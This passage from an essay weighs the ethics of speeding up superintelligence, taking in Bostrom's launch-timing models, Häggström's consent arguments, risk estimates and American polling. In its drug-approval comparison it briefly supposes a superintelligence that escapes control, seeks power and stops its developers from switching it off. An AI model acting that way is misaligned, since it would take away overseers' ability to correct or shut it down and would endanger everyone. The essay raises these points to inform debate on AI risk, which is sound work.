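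Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. He expects most people would refuse to gamble everyone's life for the chance to live to 1,000, even at a 1 percent risk. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently after thinking about their own deaths. But if he is right, going ahead for people's own good would be paternalistic, apart from the problem that nobody has asked for their consent.

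The model also treats immediate death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter pointed out that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If so, a launch that kills nobody could still be worse than no launch, and a limit based on the risk of death alone would be too high.

### Killing 97 percent to save 3 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. This led a critic to propose a second deal, a launch certain to kill a random 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Everyone's life expectancy would be the same as in the original gamble, so the simple model implies accepting both deals or neither, although most people would call the second one mass murder.

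Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that an increase doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that the second deal would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, and that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology progress.

The point about inequality is fair, but it doesn't make the original gamble look much better. About 250 million people would survive under the second deal and could have descendants, while the original gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing has a reason to prefer the second deal, but that deal is plainly unacceptable.

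The point about killing creates a problem for the wider case for speed. Advocates who treat a death from delay as equivalent to a death from AI, as Andreessen's talk of murder suggests, can't also object to the lottery because it involves killing. If killing is worse than letting die, the launch becomes harder to justify too, because a company whose AI kills everyone has done more than let technology progress. Bostrom's later models are more cautious than the simple one, but they still compare launch dates by what people can expect to gain and give no extra weight to the deaths that a launch would cause.

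### Longer lives without superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on developing superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they hope humanity will eventually build it safely. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they deny that the only options are to gamble now or never have the benefits. They think a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the sick people it was supposed to save. They argue that those people would have a better chance if society put its effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI systems designed only for medical research.

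They also recommend brain preservation. If a future AI is advanced enough to stop ageing, it could probably restore a person from a well-preserved brain, so someone who dies during the delay might not miss the benefit. In Bostrom's model, if preservation worked half the time and everyone used it, only half as many people would die permanently during a delay. If safety work reduced the risk by 10 percent a year, the launch should then wait until the risk had fallen to about 10 percent, instead of 19 percent.

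Bostrom accepts that medical progress would justify a longer delay. If we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replies that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation, even though it may already work.

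These alternatives don't yet help most of the 170,000 people who die each day. But his main tables assume that the death rate will stay the same until superintelligence arrives, however long that takes. This is reasonable for a two-year delay but much less so for a twenty-year one. Some defenders of acceleration reply that medical AI alone would achieve little, because new treatments also need factories, trials and clinics, and only general-purpose AI can speed up all of those. They may be right, but by the same argument a superintelligence would also need time to deliver its cures.

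### How large is the danger?

Several researchers gave estimates in 2026 that we can compare with Bostrom's limits. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. He gave no number, and a takeover might not kill everyone.

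Surveys of researchers give lower figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, though between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In *The Problem*, however, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call extinction the "expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

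All the numerical estimates except the last are far below 97 percent, so on Bostrom's simplest assumptions launching now would be better than never launching. Irving's estimate is above the 33 percent limit that applies if AI adds only 20 years of life, and above the 44 percent limit that comes from discounting at 3 percent a year.

These limits apply only to a choice between now and never. The estimates are very different if waiting is possible and safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. At a 10 percent risk, it is best under Bostrom's formula to launch immediately, but if the world's actual death rate replaces the one he uses, it is best to wait more than four years. At Irving's 50 percent, the best wait is over nine years on Bostrom's figures and much longer with the actual death rate. So someone can agree with Bostrom that the gamble is better than never having superintelligence,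 put the risk at 10 percent, and still have a self-interested reason to want a delay.

The estimates also differ from the model's input, which is the chance of catastrophe *if* someone launches a superintelligence now. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade and presumably allows for the chance that nobody builds one in that time. If that chance were 50 percent, a 10 percent overall risk would mean a 20 percent risk from a launch.

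### Is it like approving a drug?

The case for faster AI is much like the economists' case against slow drug approval. Both are about people who die before a cure arrives and whom nobody can identify afterwards. Both also depend on how much of the delay is avoidable and what other treatments patients could have. Bostrom's surgery comparison resembles Montazerhodjat and Lo's case for looser standards when a disease is deadly, but extended to everyone on the grounds that ageing is also fatal. But the average person has 40 years in which a safer treatment might arrive, far longer than a patient with pancreatic cancer can wait.

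The comparison is weakest for finding and correcting mistakes. A company tests a new drug on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, so a dangerous drug usually harms a small number of people first. Developers can test a superintelligence in a confined setting, but they can't give it to 1,000 people to see whether it takes over the world, because even a small launch of a system that can escape control endangers everyone.

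Researchers could also measure the harm from Vioxx because many similar patients had never taken it. A worldwide AI launch would expose everyone, so there would be no one to compare with and no one left to recover if it went wrong.

Merck withdrew Vioxx late, but doing so still protected everyone who would have taken the drug afterwards. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to withdraw it, and one that only sought power might prevent its developers from switching it off.

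Regulators also make hundreds of decisions, so the benefits of good drugs can outweigh the harm from a few bad ones. But if the first superintelligence kills everyone, later successes can't make up for it.

Defenders of acceleration reply that aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safe because people used them and learned from accidents. This is a good argument for releasing weaker AI systems, whose failures people can survive and study. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through many small steps instead of a single launch, and the early steps could work much like drug trials. But the people who made flying safer could examine the wreckage after each crash, so this is no reason to hurry past the point at which a failure could leave nobody to investigate it.

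## Who bears the danger of faster AI without sharing the gain?

If a superintelligence killed everyone, the people who had opposed building it would die too. If it went well, its benefits might reach far fewer people, because some would die before the new treatments arrived and others might never afford them. Bostrom's simplest model treats everyone as an average person with 40 years left to live, so it can't show who would lose from a launch.

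### Behind the average

Suppose that a successful launch adds only 20 years to people's lives, the more modest of the two futures Bostrom considers. For someone with *L* years left, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*)(*L* + 20) > *L*, or equivalently *x* < 20/(*L* + 20)

The average person should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. The table illustrates the limits for three invented people and is not a forecast.

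| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking | Change in life expectancy at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, gets the treatment | 5 | 25 | 80% | Up 12.5 years |
| Young, gets the treatment | 60 | 80 | 25% | Down 4 years |
| Young, never gets the treatment | 60 | 60 | None | Down 18 years |

At a 30 percent risk, the average person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but it falls for both young people. The one who gets the treatment loses only in expectation, since she gains if the launch goes well, but the other gains nothing even then.

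At this level of risk, anyone with more than about 47 years left, which is roughly everyone under 30, loses expected years of life. The world's median age is a little over 30, so a launch that helps the average person would shorten the expected lives of nearly half of humanity.

An ex ante contractualist, who decides by the strongest individual claim, might still accept the launch if everyone got the treatment, because the old person gains more than any young person loses. But a young person who never gets the treatment loses 18 years, while even a patient about to die gains at most 14. If we measure claims in expected years of life, the young person's claim is the strongest and the launch is wrong.

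If AI adds far more than 20 years, access matters more than age. If success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years, even a young person who gets the treatment should accept a 96 percent risk when the alternative is never launching. If only 2 percent of people get it, launching at a 30 percent risk still raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 47, but the other 98 percent lose an average of 12 years each.

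Age matters again if developers can wait for a safer launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's rule for timing a launch, someone with 5 years left should want it immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is about 13 percent. By then, more than 90 percent of the people with 5 years left would have died. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait even longer, because the rule is based on a 1-in-60 chance of dying each year, and her real chance is about 1 in 1,400.

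### Should the worst off come first?

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and sick also have less time to wait for the risk to fall.

He argues that this strengthens the case for speed. *Prioritarians* believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the worse off gain most from an early launch, a prioritarian should want it sooner than someone who weighs everyone's gains equally.

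People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom makes this point in reply to the objection that younger populations have more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in average remaining years is smaller.

It is less obvious whether the old are worse off than the young. They have fewer years left but have already had more life. Bostrom thinks past years should not count by themselves. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just because he has lived less. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries this still tends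 to favour the old, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

However, he ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, and a failed launch changes that ranking. A child killed by the launch at 10 lives a far shorter life than a man who dies at 80 during a delay. If short lives deserve extra weight, the child's death should count for more than the man's, which is a prioritarian argument for caution.

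The argument also depends on the worst off getting the treatments. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, and that the people who carry out a successful launch might gain unusual profits and glory, but he leaves these questions outside his paper. The answers could reverse his conclusion. At a 30 percent risk, a poor woman with 30 years left gains an average of 5 years if she would get a treatment that adds 20, and loses an average of 9 if she wouldn't. The launch raises her life expectancy only if her chance of getting the treatment is above about 64 percent. If it is lower, giving priority to people like her is a reason to wait.

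### Who is likely to get the benefits?

Nobody can measure who will get treatments that do not exist yet, but the record of existing medicines is not encouraging. Even in a rich country like Australia, drug companies often apply for approval so late that a patient with a year to live would die before the regulator received the application. Superintelligence might eventually make medicine cheap enough for everyone, but the people with the strongest reason to want faster AI need treatment soon.

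People who don't use AI can still benefit from it or bear some of its costs. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 38 percent of American adults said in November 2025 that they never used AI for personal activities, down from 51 percent in April. Some of them may benefit if their doctor uses AI to find a tumour, for example, but they may also pay more for electricity because of a nearby data centre.

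People seem unwilling to pay much for their neighbours' use of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent of respondents said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. The poll measures what people say they would accept, not what data centres actually cost them.

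Still, $5 a month is a tiny burden compared with the danger. At the US health department's value for a statistical life, $60 a year is worth about as much as avoiding a 1-in-230,000 risk of death. The median forecast in surveys of AI researchers is often a 5 percent risk of extinction.

Seven in 10 Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), and the youngest adults are the most pessimistic. If the majority is right, some people will lose their income to a technology whose profits go to others. Governments could share the gains by taxing those profits and spending the money on the people who lost income, but nobody can guarantee before a launch that they will.

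### The taxi driver who asks

Even if everyone stood to gain, it might be wrong to gamble with their lives without asking them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap to save five minutes, and you would of course refuse, because the jump has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

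Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision, as head of the AI company OpenAI, about whether to release its GPT-5 model. Altman doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe, far more is at stake, and he has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

He is right about the uncertainty and the failure to ask. But higher stakes include larger benefits, and someone who thinks superintelligence will cure ageing will say that the taxi is going to a hospital. A dying passenger might want the driver to jump the gap while her grandson begs the driver to stop. The driver still has to ask the passengers, but they may disagree.

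OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no such catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence that the decision was safe, because a decision with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would still avoid one 99 times out of 100.

People have taken a chance with everyone's lives before. Häggström describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but in their report, dated the year after the first test, they still called further work "highly desirable". When the test went ahead in July 1945, the people who approved it did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

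### Consent from eight billion people

Doctors need each patient's informed consent, and by the same reasoning AI companies would seem to need ours. Häggström accepts the usual objection that giving everyone a veto would block nearly every large project. But an arrangement without one would not be informed consent, because, in Hansson's words, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

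Häggström concludes that companies need democratic consent instead. He points out that even a successful superintelligence would transform work and the rest of society, so people have a stake in the decision beyond their survival. He thinks this consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

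This is a more realistic standard than unanimous consent, but it leaves open who should vote. The leading companies are American, but Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Their vote could not authorise a risk to everyone else, just as the beneficiaries in WIDE could not consent for the people they endanger. Häggström partly addresses this by calling for binding international agreements soon after American regulation.

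A worldwide vote could still be unfair to the young. In the example with a 20-year gain and a 30 percent risk, people over about 30 benefit and younger people lose. Most adults are over 30, so a majority would approve the launch if voters followed their own interests. Children, who have some of the most to lose, could not vote.

### The Faust parameter

Voters would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

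Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. The difference matters because a person might accept very little risk to learn what preceded the Big Bang and much more to cure cancer. The limits of 80 percent, 25 percent and zero in the table above are also Faust parameters of a kind, for people who care only about their life expectancy.

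With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't think such figures settle the matter when probabilities are extremely small, since philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. He declines to give his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He argues that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a system.

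He also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from rival companies. After *n* such releases with independent risks, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the total risk is about 18 percent after 10 releases and passes 50 percent after 35. Keeping the total for 35 releases at 2 percent would require a risk of only about 0.06 percent per release, or 1 in 1,700. The total would grow more slowly if the risks were not independent, for example if one safe system made its successor more likely to be safe. But if each company considers only its own next model, nobody is responsible for keeping the total below the limit.

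A more basic problem is that a Faust parameter describes one person's willingness to gamble. Even if Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk to his own life, that doesn't show that he, or a company that agrees with him, may impose that risk on a neighbour who would accept none.

### What Americans say they want

Opinion polls give some idea of what people exposed to the danger think. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly.

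In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that same month, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A larger share, 86 percent, favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Support for a complete stop depends on the other options in the question. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But Common Dreams reports that in a Data for Progress poll, more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set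 safety rules, and to ban superintelligence. Many people who would choose a slowdown from a list would probably also support a pause if asked about it alone.

Fear of falling behind China doesn't seem to persuade many voters to favour faster AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, respondents preferred scientific organisations and government regulators as decision-makers, and AI companies came fourth.

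American polls suggest that older people are less keen on fast AI development than younger people, the reverse of what we would expect if people judged AI mainly by how long they could expect to live. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. Young adults are not enthusiastic either. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened most among them.

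Differences in attitude by income don't fit Bostrom's expectation either. A researcher commenting on a survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) said that poorer Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit. Bostrom explains such results by suggesting that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. These explanations are reasonable, but poorer people may also understand their interests well and doubt that they will get a fair share of the benefits.

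### What a poll can authorise

A poll cannot substitute for consent. A sample of 2,140 people can represent a whole country's opinions fairly accurately, but people who were not interviewed have agreed to nothing. Even the respondents were not asked whether they would accept a particular chance of death in return for a particular chance of a longer life. Someone who says that AI is developing at the right pace may be thinking of chatbots, and someone who says it is too fast may be worried about jobs or about criminals using AI. In the September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about AI acting on its own.

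Polls are better evidence against consent. A company that claims people would accept the gamble if asked has to explain why most Americans already say AI is moving too fast. It could answer that they would change their minds if they knew more about the benefits. That is possible, but then the company should try to persuade them before it launches.

Refusing also requires less information than consenting. A patient's consent to an operation is valid only if she knows the risks, but her refusal counts even if her reasons are poor. The comparison is imperfect, because she decides only for herself, while a majority that wants to slow AI down also decides for people who may die waiting. Those people's claims still count if they are outvoted.

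American opinion is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI. People in countries with worse healthcare might be more willing to take the risk, especially if they expect to share the benefits.

### The people who would choose the risk

A government may seem to have no more right to stop people from taking a gamble they want than companies have to gamble with everyone's lives. Aaronson makes a version of this argument. He says we could also ask who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars and the internet. Now that people have seen what AI can do, he asks, "by what right does anyone take it away?" He adds that restricting a technology usually requires government force. He also says that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure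 they were preventing disasters, but made the world more dependent on fossil fuels.

Aaronson's examples are a good warning that delay can do harm and that its supporters may not notice. But he was defending chatbots that a hundred million people had already signed up to use and that, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. Halting superintelligence would not require taking those chatbots away. The printing press also caused upheaval, but no one had reason to think the first press might kill everyone.

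The argument is more persuasive when a dying person makes it. A woman with a year to live may accept an 80 percent chance of immediate death for a 20 percent chance of a cure, and if the treatment were an ordinary operation, the decision would be hers. A ban on superintelligence takes this chance away from her, and even if governments lift it after ten years, she will already have died.

However, the freedom to risk her own life doesn't include the freedom to risk other people's. She may have a dangerous operation, but she may not demand one that has the same chance of killing everyone in the hospital. Because nobody can launch a superintelligence only for volunteers, her consent covers just one of the eight billion lives at stake. Her wishes still give her a claim to be saved, which others must weigh against their own claims not to be killed.

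Governments could meet part of her claim by letting dying patients try medicines designed with weaker AI systems before those medicines have the evidence regulators normally require. This would probably give her a much smaller chance of a cure than a successful superintelligence would, but only the people who chose the treatment would bear its risks.
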